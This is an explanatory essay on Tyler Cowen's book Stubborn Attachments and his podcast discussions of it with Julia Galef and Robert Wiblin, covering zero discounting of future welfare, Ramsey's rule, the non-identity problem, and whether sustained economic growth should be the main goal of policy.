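# Tyler Cowen's Stubborn Attachments and His Rationally Speaking Interview with Julia Galef

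## The interview, the book and the people involved

*Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018, is a short book of moral and political philosophy by the American economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen argues that a society should maximise its rate of sustainable economic growth, so far as human rights allow, because the welfare of future people counts as much as the welfare of people alive now. On 29 April 2019, the podcast Rationally Speaking released episode 232, an interview with Cowen by its host, Julia Galef. Cowen had come to talk about his next book, *Big Business*, and Galef brought up *Stubborn Attachments* only in one exchange near the end.

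Cowen's fullest recorded defence of the book came seven months before his interview with Galef. On 21 September 2018, Robert Wiblin questioned him about it at length, and Cowen released the conversation on his own podcast, Conversations with Tyler, as *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*. Most of what Cowen has said aloud about discounting, growth and the risk of collapse comes from that conversation.

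### Cowen, Galef and Wiblin

Cowen holds a chair in economics at George Mason University, where he also runs the Mercatus Center, a research centre. He co-writes a popular economics blog. In *Tyler Cowen on Stubborn Attachments*, an episode of the podcast Economic Rockstar, he described the book as an account of what he is stubbornly attached to, naming growth, liberty, human rights and sustainability.

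Galef studies how people form beliefs and how they could do it better. She started Rationally Speaking in 2010 with a co-host, Massimo Pigliucci, and has hosted it alone since 2015, according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. In *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong*, Wiblin (2017) introduced her as a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which dates from 2012. In keeping with this interest in judgment, some of her sharpest questions to Cowen were about how sure he was, as well as what he believed.

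Wiblin was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their careers. He is a long-standing figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to apply evidence and careful reasoning to charity and other ways of helping people. Many of its members accept some form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Wiblin was a friendly questioner. He told Cowen that reading the blog had prompted him to switch to economics as an undergraduate, and that they agreed on a great deal before they "slightly diverge at the conclusions". Cowen calls himself a fan of effective altruism but thinks its discussions have neglected economic growth, and he wants the book to correct that.

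### Twenty years of drafts

Cowen worked on *Stubborn Attachments* for about twenty years. Its publisher is Stripe Press, which belongs to the payments company Stripe. The publisher describes the book as the culmination of two decades of thinking, in text carried on Cowen's blog in Marginal Revolution's *Stripe Press* (2018). A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *Stubborn Attachments is being published by Stripe Press* (2018), Cowen gave the full title, *Stubborn Attachments: A Vision for a Society of Free, Prosperous, and Responsible Individuals*, and a release date of 16 October.

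Cowen told Wiblin that earlier versions of the manuscript had "much, much more on existential risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He spent years cutting that material. The jurist Richard Posner had written one of the first books on the subject, others had followed, and Cowen decided that growth was the idea that still needed an advocate. He said he had never repudiated what he cut. The book's emphasis therefore partly reflects what other people had already written, and its relative silence on extinction does not necessarily mean that Cowen thought extinction mattered less.

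The other starting point was Derek Parfit, the British philosopher with whom Cowen once wrote a paper on discounting. Cowen explained Parfit's influence in "The Case for the Longer Term", a January 2019 essay that opens the Cato Unbound debate introduced in *About this Issue*. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked whether consequentialism, the view that the rightness of a choice depends on its results, could give coherent advice at all. He also argued in an appendix that society should not value benefits less because they come later, but he did not discuss economic growth. Cowen suggests reading *Stubborn Attachments* as an attempt to work out the appendix's practical consequences.

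### The argument in four steps

Cowen's argument starts from the premise that future welfare counts fully. Economists usually apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down a future benefit when comparing it with a present one. Cowen doesn't object to a company discounting its cash flows, since money in hand can earn interest. He objects to pure time preference, which means counting someone's well-being for less only because it comes later, and he holds that this rate should be about zero. In the Cato essay he allows that it need not always be exactly zero, as long as the chance of a much better future carries decisive weight in present choices.

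The rate at which one discounts future well-being strongly affects the value of a lasting reform. If a reform makes every future year better by the same amount, forever, then at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the gain a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of this year's gain, and about 95 per cent of the reform's total value falls within the first sixty years. With no discounting, the hundredth year counts as much as the first, and so does the thousandth if anyone is alive to enjoy it. The number of years to count then depends on the time horizon, which is how long civilisation will last.

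Cowen's next point is that growth compounds. He compares it to the Crusonia plant, an imaginary crop that keeps growing from its own seed, which he takes from the University of Chicago economist Frank Knight. Cowen told Wiblin that a modern, well-functioning economy is the closest real equivalent, because people come up with new ideas, most ideas do not disappear, and later generations build on them. Small differences in the growth rate then become large differences in living standards. In the Cato essay he calculates that an extra two percentage points of growth a year would make income after 55.5 years three times what it would otherwise have been (1.02^55.5 ≈ 3).

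This matters morally only if being richer is good for people, and Cowen thinks it plainly is when the difference in wealth is large. He wants to see growth in Wealth Plus, a broad measure of the value a society produces, which adds such things as leisure and a clean environment to the output recorded in national accounts. A country that raised its gross domestic product by working everyone to exhaustion and poisoning its rivers might not be growing at all by this measure.

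The third step depends on the word "sustainable". Sustainable economic growth can continue over the long run without causing a collapse that ends it. By Cowen's standard, someone who doubles the growth rate for thirty years and wrecks civilisation in the thirty-first has failed badly, since all the later years count too. To sum up the book, Wiblin chose a passage in which Cowen lists three questions that deserve more attention: how to boost growth, how to make civilisation more stable, and how to deal with environmental problems. Cowen agreed that it was a key passage. Two of those questions are about keeping growth going, which is easy to forget when people describe the book simply as a case for growth.

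Finally, Cowen believes that human rights rule out some acts even if they would raise long-run growth. The example he gave Wiblin was the torture and slaughter of innocent babies. He defends this view by appealing to intuition, and thinks a person who cannot see that such an act is horrible is hard to reason with any further. In the Cato essay, he lists sustainable growth and absolute human rights as the "two and only two" stubborn attachments.

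Cowen treats the two attachments very unequally, though. He says he does little more than mention that rights exist, and he calls them a placeholder in the argument. He told Wiblin that rights may go beyond a ban on aggression, so that people might sometimes have a right to be rescued, but he left the question open. A short list of rights against atrocities would leave almost every growth policy untouched, but a right to rescue could be expensive and might require the kind of redistribution that Cowen opposes where it slows growth. The book therefore does not settle whether the fourth step is a minor proviso or a serious restriction.

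### What Cowen and Galef talked about

Most of episode 232 concerned *Big Business: A Love Letter to an American Anti-Hero*. According to Rationally Speaking's summary, Galef and Cowen discussed why anti-capitalist feeling had grown, whether it was justified, and how far corporations were to blame for stagnant wages, the rising cost of living and the slow response to climate change. They also discussed some long-standing disagreements about how to communicate, whether people should bet on their beliefs, and whether making the public more optimistic about technology would help, which Galef doubted. The exchange on *Stubborn Attachments* began when she asked why Cowen promotes growth while Wiblin promotes reducing global catastrophic risk, the risk of a worldwide disaster, including one that humanity would recover from.

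The podcast directory podm8 lists twenty-five episodes of Rationally Speaking for 2018, the year the book was released, numbered 199 to 223, and Cowen is not a guest on any of them. The closest in subject is number 215, from August, in which Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told Galef why he thinks about humanity's long-term future. They discussed the common objection that nobody can predict or steer that future, which also applies to Cowen's book.

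### How sure is Cowen?

One of Galef and Cowen's disagreements about communication bears directly on *Stubborn Attachments*. Galef reminded Cowen that in 2008 he had said political beliefs deserve about 60-40 confidence, which means expecting to be wrong about two times in five. She objected that he sounds much surer than that in his brisk, provocative writing and talking. Her challenge is fair, given that the book's title includes the word "stubborn" and Cowen ends his summary of it with "economic growth, full steam ahead".

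Cowen had addressed essentially this point in writing three months before the episode. In the Cato Unbound essay, he gives an example he says is deliberately oversimplified, in which one policy for maximising growth has a two per cent chance of being right and every rival has a one per cent chance. He argues that one should back the first policy without being dogmatic about it, since it is still very probably wrong. In the book, he compares choosing one's politics to betting at the start of the season on the favourite to win the World Series. No other team is a better bet, but the favourite loses most years. Cowen regards this modesty about being right as a strength of his argument.

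This seems right as an account of how to choose, since a person can consistently act wholeheartedly on an option that will probably fail if the alternatives are worse. But it does not quite answer Galef's complaint, which was about how Cowen comes across. A listener who hears only the confident sentence cannot tell whether he is convinced of a view or gives it a two per cent chance and finds the alternatives worse. The dispute about betting is therefore more relevant than it may look, because a bet shows how confident someone is, which a tone of voice can hide. A person who really is 60 per cent confident should be willing to risk up to 60 dollars to win 40, and should refuse to risk more.

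Cowen applies his modesty mainly to means. He thinks economists have a fairly good idea of which policies damage growth and a much weaker one of which policies boost it significantly, and he recommends investing in good institutions partly because they are likely to bring benefits across many different futures. He sounds firmer about the goal itself. Still, when Wiblin asked for the most plausible alternative to his view, Cowen named historical pessimism, the idea that civilisation will soon end or slide backwards, and admitted that he had not refuted it. He put illustrative odds of 63 to 37 on progress over decline, which is close to the confidence he had recommended in 2008. He held to his view on expected-value grounds, arguing that if progress is possible at all, the good at stake is so large that it dominates the calculation.

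Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth who replied to the Cato essay, accepted the case for growth but complained that Cowen was "maddeningly difficult to pin down" on trade-offs. Kim wanted to see how much growth a country loses when it spends a dollar on a community college instead of leaving it to the market. Cowen's modesty about which policies boost growth makes it hard for him to give a figure.

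## Why future welfare should count as much as present welfare

### What a discount rate does to the future

Discounting converts a future benefit into its present value, the amount that would count for the same if it arrived today. The formula is

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

where PV is the present value, B is the size of the benefit, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. At 5 per cent, 100 dollars due next year has a present value of 100/1.05, or about 95 dollars, and 100 dollars due in two years is worth about 91.

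Discounting makes little difference over a few years, but it compounds. At an annual discount rate of r, one life saved today counts as much as (1 + r)^t lives saved t years from now. Cowen (2007) calculated this number for several rates in *Caring about the Distant Future*, a law review article that anticipates much of the book.

| Years from now | 1% a year | 3% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year |
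|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 117 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 13,781 |
| 500 | 145 | 2.6 million | 39 billion | 5 × 10^20 |

At a 5 per cent discount rate, one life today counts for as much as about 39 billion lives in 500 years, nearly five times the number of people now alive. At 1 per cent, it counts for as much as 145. The formula also applies between two future dates, so at 5 per cent one death in 200 years is as bad as 131.5 deaths in 300 years, although nobody alive today will see either date. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *The Economist covers Stubborn Attachments* (2018) quotes a passage in which the magazine cites the figure for a single century and asks whether it is really ethical to save one life now at the expense of so many later.

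### Discounting money without discounting people

A zero rate on well-being does not require a zero rate on money. Economists usually explain the difference with a rule named after Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, the lowest riskless return that justifies giving up consumption today to fund a project. The rate of pure time preference is δ (delta), g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. If η is 1, a person who consumes twice as much benefits half as much from an extra dollar.

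Suppose that δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. Then r = 0 + 1 × 2% = 2%. After a century of such growth, people consume about seven times as much as they do now, so an extra dollar does them about a seventh as much good. Discounting at 2 per cent reduces the dollar's value by the same factor, but their pain and deaths still count in full because δ is zero. If consumption were going to shrink by 1 per cent a year instead, r would be minus 1 per cent, because an extra dollar would do more good for the poorer people of the future than it does now.

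According to Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1 per cent, and their dispute about how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions comes largely from differences of this kind. Well-being a century from now counts for about 23 per cent of well-being today at Nordhaus's rate and about 90 per cent at Stern's. Stern discounted it only to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out.

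Cowen drops δ when comparing generations. He also replaces the second term with rough judgments about how well off people are, because a formula for the value of one more dollar is a poor guide to the value of a whole life or civilisation. People can invest money to have more of it later, but they can't do the same with happiness.

### Cowen's case for a zero rate

Cowen's first example in Conversations with Tyler was that, if you apply a discount rate of 5 or 7 per cent to a question about the whole of society, five cents today can be worth more than saving the entire world hundreds of years from now. He didn't show the calculation, but the claim holds up. If each of eight billion lives is worth 10 million dollars, five cents today is worth more than all of them after about 620 years at 7 per cent, or 860 years at 5 per cent. A lower rate only postpones the result. Wiblin applied the same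 reasoning to the past and pointed out that it would make Tutankhamun more important than everyone alive today. Even at 1 per cent a year, Tutankhamun's life would count for more than 100 trillion present lives.

Cowen then compared time with space. Most people accept that suffering matters just as much when it happens on another continent, and he sees no reason to treat a distant century differently.

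This line of thought goes back to Parfit, who directly criticized economists' practice of discounting the future in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981). The longer essay behind it, *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, includes accidental deaths from escaped radiation among the harms at stake. Cowen and Parfit then co-wrote *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). In a passage Cowen quotes, they ask readers to imagine learning at twenty-one that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Their point is that a harm is just as real when it occurs, however long ago someone chose to impose it.

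Our preference for having good things sooner might justify δ within one person's life, but not between generations. In Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019), Cowen allows that a utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences can't simply dismiss a person's preference for getting something early, even if it is irrational. Between generations, the person who gains and the person who loses are different people, so there is no such preference to satisfy. Our unborn great-great-grandchildren are not sitting around waiting for their benefits, as Cowen puts it, and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us.

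The astronauts are Cowen's most unusual example. He had already used them in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of relativity* (2006), in an excerpt from his work in progress on discounting. Under relativity, a crew travelling at close to the speed of light ages only a few years while thousands or millions of years pass on Earth. Suppose they need extra fuel to land safely when they return. The benefit comes so far in our future that any ordinary discount rate makes it worthless. Discounting therefore implies that the faster the ship flies, the less its designers should spend on safety. Cowen thinks this is absurd. If we should give the astronauts their fuel, he asks, how do they differ from anyone else who will be living then?

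Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago who replied to Cowen in the Cato Unbound debate, thought this read like "a half-joke" and that the argument relied mainly on the comparison with space. The astronaut example is stronger than she allows, because it separates the date of a benefit from what usually accompanies a distant date. The astronauts already exist, we know their names, and their families are waving them off. Anyone who would still fuel the ship rejects discounting by date alone. But the same details supply an answer to Cowen's question. We sent these people into space and presumably promised to bring them home, which is not true of a stranger born in the year 1,000,000. The example therefore refutes pure time preference, but it doesn't show that we owe the stranger as much as we owe the crew.

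### Can people's choices settle the rate?

Many economists would rather infer the rate, δ, from behaviour than from thought experiments. Millner and Heal (2021) identify two dominant approaches in *Choosing the Future*, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Nordhaus, the best-known defender of the first, complained that Stern had adopted "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". His approach is to observe the return that investors require and solve Ramsey's rule for δ. If they require 5.5 per cent, consumption grows by 2 per cent and η is 2, then δ must be 5.5 − 2 × 2 = 1.5 per cent.

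Market returns matter when choosing how to help future people, but they give no reason to think that those people matter less than we do. Suppose a government puts a million dollars into a project that earns 2 per cent a year when it could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere. After a century, the project would have produced about 7 million dollars and the alternative about 131 million. The people alive then could reasonably complain that we had helped them badly. This is a good argument for choosing the better investment on their behalf, but it applies only if somebody really does invest the money and pass it on.

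Market rates also leave out future generations, the people most affected. Cowen uses a thought experiment from the philosopher John Broome, in which trustees borrow against the earnings of future generations and bid in today's markets for policies that would help them. Today's decisions would then favour the future more than they do. Cowen admits that this can't produce an exact rate, since one would need a discount rate to decide how much money the trustees could bid with. People's own choices don't reveal a single rate either. In some studies, people discount at more than 300 per cent a year over the next few weeks but barely at all between ten and twenty years from now.

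A subtler proposal is to let the discount rate fall over time. Cowen takes an example from Posner, in which the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. A dollar due in a century is then worth either 36.9 cents or 0.76 cents today. The average is about 19 cents, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7 per cent, well below the 3 per cent average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the equivalent constant rate falls towards 1 per cent. Cowen thinks a falling rate is an improvement but still fails in the very long run, because as long as the rate stays above some positive number, there is a date beyond which one life today outweighs the survival of the world.

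### Stronger duties to people close to us

Parents may favour their own children over strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. Mogensen bases the best defence of a positive δ on this fact. Most of us feel entitled to care a great deal about our children, somewhat less about our grandchildren and less again about each later generation. Kinship weakens over time, so a discount rate could be a rough measure of that decline.

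Parfit had objected to this idea on two grounds. He thought that family ties make no difference to whether we may inflict grave harm, and that the discount must eventually level off, because nobody should count their own descendants for less than living strangers. Mogensen rejects the first objection because most people would find it worse to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto somebody else's, even to save five others. He accepts that the discount must level off but denies that this is a problem. It means that later generations will disagree with us about how to weigh the same people, as we would expect if they have different children.

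Mogensen admits that this can justify only a little discounting for an individual. A constant rate of 1.5 per cent would mean helping one of us rather than 1,710 people 500 years from now. Since our descendants must count for at least as much as present-day strangers, it would also mean preferring one of us to 1,710 of those strangers, which he regards as excessive "clan loyalty". Kinship also does not help a citizen of a rich country choose between aiding poor countries now and protecting them from climate change later, since the beneficiaries are strangers either way.

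He thinks these limits largely disappear when humanity acts as a group. Suppose two mothers can rescue two of three drowning children, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third child is a stranger to both. Together they have most reason to save their own two, although neither mother individually has any reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Similarly, everyone now alive might have a shared reason to favour the next generation, because its members are our children.

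Kinship may well justify some extra concern for the near future. But it adds to the concern we owe everyone, so as kinship fades, our concern should fall no lower than what we owe a stranger. If a child counts for ten times as much as a stranger, a remote descendant might count for a tenth as much as a child, but no less. A discount rate that compounds forever would instead shrink that weight toward zero. Even at a tenth of the weight, the interests of enough future people would outweigh ours, so Cowen can accept the point about kinship and keep most of his conclusion.

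Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend a declining concern for future well-being on broader grounds, including equality and the fact that future people may never exist. Callard's worry in her debate with Cowen was more about control. She compares helping people a thousand years from now to buying a present for a teenager you last met as a toddler, only much harder. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to act on Cowen's view, but it concerns what we can do for future people. If we could foresee their suffering, it would matter just as much as present suffering.

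### The buried nuclear waste

So far the argument has assumed that we can harm or help people who don't exist yet. Parfit's non-identity problem makes that hard to explain. In the version Cowen described in Conversations with Tyler, a society buries nuclear waste, which kills millions several generations later. Burying it also changes when couples conceive, and a child conceived at another moment would be a different child. The victims would therefore never have existed if the society had disposed of its waste safely. They die of cancer at 27, but if their lives were worth living until then, it's hard to say that the decision made any of them worse off. If an act can be bad only by being worse for a particular person, then burying the waste seems to have been fine.

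Cowen answers by comparing whole futures. The future without the leaking waste contains far more good than the future with it, and he thinks that is enough to make it better, even if the two futures have no people in common. When Wiblin asked whether he therefore adds up the consequences for everybody, Cowen agreed, subject to rights. He also admitted that the argument has "something a little oddly collectivist" about it. This is a problem for a writer who wants to defend individual liberty, because the better choice increases the total good, but no individual can claim to have gained from it. Cowen could have argued instead that the victims have a right not to be poisoned, whether or not they owe their existence to the poisoner, but he says so little about rights that he can't easily rely on them here.

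Cowen is rejecting person-affecting views, the simplest of which is very hard to believe. Nearly everything we do changes who will be born, even how long we wait at a traffic light. If that removed every objection to harming future people, we could bury as much waste as we liked. David Boonin, a philosopher whom Mogensen cites, argues at length that choices that change who will be born in this way harm nobody, but most people will find it easier to doubt this claim than to accept what seems to follow from it.

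A more careful version of the objection is harder for Cowen to answer. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) points out that it might be better for a couple to wait before conceiving, so that they have a child with a better life, but that they may have no obligation to wait. If that is right, a future can be much better without our having a duty to bring it about. Cowen's comparison of whole futures shows which one is better, but not how much we must give up for it, especially when the people who would make the sacrifice already exist and could complain. The objection is compatible with setting δ at zero, since it treats unborn people of 2100 and 2500 alike.

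### How much could a zero rate demand?

Suppose the present generation can give up one unit of well-being to provide a thousandth of a unit every year from then on. With δ at 1.5 per cent, that stream is worth 0.001/0.015, or about 0.07 units, so the sacrifice is not worthwhile. With δ at zero, the total benefits match the sacrifice after a thousand years and exceed it from then on. The next generation then faces the same choice.

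Ramsey's rule shows how much people could have to save if they don't discount future welfare. If investment always earns a return of r, the best plan has consumption growing at g = (r − δ)/η, which requires people to save a share g/r of their income. When δ is zero, that share is 1/η, so people should save half their income if η is 2, and if η is 1 they should save all of it and never consume anything. This is a simple model with an endless future and returns that never fall, but it explains why many economists who find Parfit's argument appealing still want δ to be positive.

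Bernard Williams argued that we should reject utilitarianism because it asks too much of people, and he had in mind the needs of the poor. Mogensen (2021), in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that the usual picture of the problem is mistaken, because utilitarianism seems to put improving the long-term future ahead of helping people who are badly off now.

Cowen replies that mass self-sacrifice would defeat its own purpose. If everybody gave up their careers and families to serve others, "there would be no civilization left to advance." He thinks most of us serve the future by working hard, saving, building good institutions and loving our families. He accepts an uncomfortable implication for the poor. A talented entrepreneur can probably earn a better return on a given sum than a disabled great-grandmother, so a pure utilitarian has some reason to move money from her to him. Cowen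 suggests this may be a case for a rights constraint.

Cowen's reply depends on the facts, as he more or less conceded in the debate with Callard. Asked in effect what his view requires of individuals, he said that most people should give away at least a tenth of their income and stop using intoxicating substances. He added that how much they must save depends on the returns, and that the obligation is much weaker while returns remain low. If innovation became easier and returns rose, the obligation to save would grow, and the case for a zero discount rate puts no limit on it.

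Callard proposes limiting the obligation itself. She will read a student's one-page outline but not a full draft, even though reading drafts would improve the student's understanding, because she has decided that this is how much she owes each student. A society could likewise decide how much it owes to later generations and stop there. Rawls took a partly similar position, rejecting pure time preference as firmly as Parfit did but still worrying that saving for the future would impoverish the first generation. Limiting the obligation protects people alive today from ruinous demands without counting anyone's well-being for less because of when they live.

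## Why Cowen makes growth the goal

### From compounding to a policy rule

Cowen argues that if future people count in full, the most reliable way to help them is to raise the growth rate and keep it up. Over a century, growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies income by about 7.2, while growth of 1 per cent multiplies it by only 2.7, though hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year. In his Cato Unbound essay, Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, it would have been no richer than Mexico in 1990.

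A country can become rich through steady growth, even if it never grows especially fast. Cowen (2020), in *Why economic growth should be a priority for policymakers*, gives the example of Denmark, which became rich without ever being an economic miracle. Its income per head grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1890 to 1916, and a projection of that rate over the next century would have been off by only about 200 dollars a person.

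These examples all involve a lasting change in the growth rate, which most reforms may not produce. Suppose income is growing by 2 per cent a year and a reform gives the economy a one-off 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Income is then 1 per cent higher than it would have been, both next year and in a century. A reform that raises growth from 2 to 2.1 per cent does less at first, but it catches up after about ten years and leaves income about 10 per cent higher after a hundred. Economists call the first gain a level effect and the second a growth effect. Only the growth effect resembles the Crusonia plant, because its percentage gain keeps increasing.

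Scott Sumner, an economist who reviewed the book for Econlib in November 2018, guessed that about 99 per cent of growth initiatives raise the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. In his account, science and technology set a worldwide potential income, and each country reaches somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent of it. Good reforms might lift North Korea from 10 per cent of potential to South Korea's 60 per cent, but its growth would then level off. Raising the potential itself takes breakthroughs in basic science, which are hard to bring about.

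The distinction between level effects and growth effects is less sharp in practice. Cochrane (2015), in *Smith meet Jones*, argues that level effects are bigger and last longer than economists once thought. His main example is China, which grew rapidly after removing ordinary inefficiencies. In Sumner's example, North Korea would become six times richer relative to its potential. Spread over fifty years, that is about 3.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, too much for anyone living through it to dismiss as a one-off gain. But a country already near the frontier, such as the United States, where Cowen has most of his readers, can't make the same gains.

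A permanent 1 per cent gain is still worth having, especially to someone who doesn't discount the future, but it has to be weighed against other good things in the usual way. Cowen's case for putting growth ahead of nearly everything else is much stronger for policies that change the growth rate.

### Does early prosperity last?

Even a large gain does little for the distant future if it fades. In Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin recalled learning as a student that some national output series seem to have a "unit root", meaning shocks never wear off. If output jumps by 1 per cent this year, it stays 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Cowen replied that countries that did well several hundred years ago still seem to benefit, and he mentioned a paper in which a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps predict its prosperity today.

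Later work has weakened this kind of evidence. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-examined more than two dozen studies that trace modern outcomes to the distant past. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so data on several hundred regions contain far fewer independent observations. When Kelly replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that had a similar spatial pattern, the noise often explained modern outcomes at least as well.

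Even if regions did stay rich for very long periods, that would both help and hurt Cowen's argument. A region might have stayed rich since the year 500 because of its harbours or its culture, rather than because early gains compounded. And the more the distant past determines which regions are rich today, the less a reform can change that. South Korea seems to me much better evidence, since it was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s and has kept its gains.

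High growth rates don't last as well as high incomes. Cowen's source for Denmark's steadiness is a 2014 paper by Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, which mainly argues that unusually fast growth tends to slow towards the average. Cowen said the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress reverts, leaving only temporary improvements.

### Ranking societies when some people lose

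Cowen also offers growth as a way around a philosophical problem. Nearly every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have long doubted that anyone can add up the gains and losses. They agree that Pareto improvements, which help somebody and hurt nobody, are good, but these are rare. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Cowen told Wiblin that results like this had made economists sceptical about judging what is better for society.

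Cowen starts with gaps in living standards too large to dispute. Denmark is a better place to live than Burkina Faso, and better today than it was in 1930. When living standards are three to five times higher in one society than in another, he told Wiblin, the richer society is better, and people's choices about where to migrate support that judgment. He then reasons backwards that if the much richer society is better, we can endorse the policies that lead to it, although some individuals will lose along the way.

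This is another reason the size of the growth effect matters. A society that grows one percentage point faster each year takes about 110 years to become three times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If it grows only a tenth of a point faster, it takes more than 1,100 years. A one-off gain of 1 per cent never makes it three times as rich, so we can't use Cowen's method to judge whether such a gain justifies the losses that come with it.

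The losses can also last a long time. Cowen accepts that the British working class often saw no significant rise in real wages until the 1840s, decades after the Industrial Revolution began. He still thinks Britain was right to industrialise. Most people alive today would probably agree, but a labourer who died in 1830 may have suffered from it without sharing the gains.

Callard objected to adding up gains and losses when lives are at stake. In the book, Cowen proposes spending much less on the elderly and more on the young, and in Cato Unbound's *The Radicalism of Stubborn Attachments* (2019) he cited this proposal as evidence that he wasn't defending the status quo. Part of his reasoning is that a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends. Callard answered that a new child can't replace someone who has died the way one house can replace another. Cowen replied that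 if lives can't be compared at all, nobody can rank the policies that affect them, even though governments have to choose among those policies.

Cowen is right that governments must choose, but it doesn't follow that lives are partly replaceable. Callard also noticed that the argument no longer involved growth. She suggested that people who expect good care in old age might take more risks when young, which might make the economy grow faster.

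### Does more income make people happier?

Cowen's ranking assumes that richer societies contain better lives, but older survey research found that average happiness barely rose once national income passed roughly 10,000 dollars per person. Cowen points out that richer people within a country report being happier than poorer people. He also told Wiblin that surveys reach only the living, so they miss everyone who died because nobody had yet invented the medicine they needed.

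His main reply is that people in different countries may use the same words differently. Kenyans report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do, which he attributes to lower expectations rather than better hospitals. People in rich countries may likewise reserve the word "happy" for something more demanding. This is plausible, but if it's right, the surveys aren't evidence for or against growth. The comparison within countries has a different weakness, because a person who earns more than the neighbours gains status as well as comfort, and growth can't raise everybody's status at once. Cowen doubts that competition for status cancels most of the gain.

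Newer research has strengthened the evidence that individuals with higher incomes are happier. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and Emotional Well-being*, found that happiness among working Americans generally kept rising with income, well past the 75,000 dollars at which Kahneman had earlier reported a plateau. It levelled off only for the least happy fifth or so, at about 100,000 dollars. But this compares people at one time, and long-run trends are more relevant to Cowen's argument. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, found that, over the long run, happiness did not rise significantly faster in countries whose incomes grew faster, which counts against his argument.

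Sumner shares some of the doubt. He thinks we are on a "hedonic treadmill", so a small, fuzzy black-and-white television gives less pleasure now than it did in 1960. He still supports growth, because he thinks it would be worth pursuing even if there were only a 20 per cent chance that wealth makes people happier.

### The value of an extra dollar

Suppose that income does make people happier, but at the diminishing rate that Ramsey's rule describes when η is 1. Well-being can then be written as

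u = ln(c)

where u is well-being, c is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling consumption then always adds the same amount, about 0.69, whether a person goes from 10,000 to 20,000 dollars or from 100,000 to 200,000. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, two economists on whose work Cowen relies, found roughly this pattern in surveys.

If consumption grows in line with income, steady exponential growth raises well-being by the same amount each year. A century of 2 per cent growth adds ln(7.2), or about 2.0, to each person's well-being, and a century of 1 per cent growth adds about 1.0. The faster-growing society ends up 2.7 times as rich as the slower one, but its people have gained only twice as much well-being.

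Sumner would not be surprised if each doubling of income raised well-being by only 1 or 2 per cent, at least for people whose basic needs are met. The extra percentage point of growth adds about 1.4 doublings of income over the century, so on his guess it would raise their well-being by about 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. That seems a modest gain from a hundred years of better policy, although it would be larger over a longer period.

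Cowen partly accepts this, writing in Cato Unbound that a utilitarian has "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a comfortable level. His stronger reasons come from pluralism, the view that several things matter besides happiness. He thinks richer societies produce more art, more discovery and kinder relations at work, and he values these for their own sake. A reader who cares only about happiness therefore has less reason to value growth than Cowen does.

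The same formula strengthens the case for redistribution. Taking 1,000 dollars from someone who consumes 200,000 a year lowers their well-being by 0.005, while giving it to someone who consumes 20,000 raises theirs by 0.049, nearly ten times as much. Cowen would weigh this gain against the effect on growth. According to Comment's *The Elusive Common Good*, his rule is to redistribute up to the point that maximises sustainable growth, which could mean more redistribution than now or less. For example, he favours programmes against malnutrition because well-fed people are more productive.

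Suppose a programme raises average well-being by 0.05 a year but lowers the growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point. The lost growth reduces well-being by about 0.001 in the first year, 0.002 in the second and so on. The yearly loss matches the benefit after fifty years, and the total loss overtakes the total benefit after a hundred. With no discounting and a long time horizon, the programme is a mistake. But if it makes the economy permanently 1 per cent poorer without changing the growth rate, the loss is only 0.01 a year, which is always less than the benefit.

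Much of the argument about redistribution therefore depends on whether taxes slow growth or merely make the economy less efficient. Sumner adds that what matters is who consumes, since a rich person who invests an extra dollar is already helping later generations. He sees more reason to feel guilty about spending $500 million on oneself.

### What counts as growth

Cowen wants to maximise Wealth Plus, but he argues that gross domestic product (GDP) is usually a close enough guide to it. He cites a study in which GDP and a broader index of welfare had a correlation of 0.98 across countries. That is strong evidence that rich countries are better places to live than poor ones. But a particular policy might raise output a little at the expense of leisure or clean air without changing the overall pattern, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether any one policy improves welfare.

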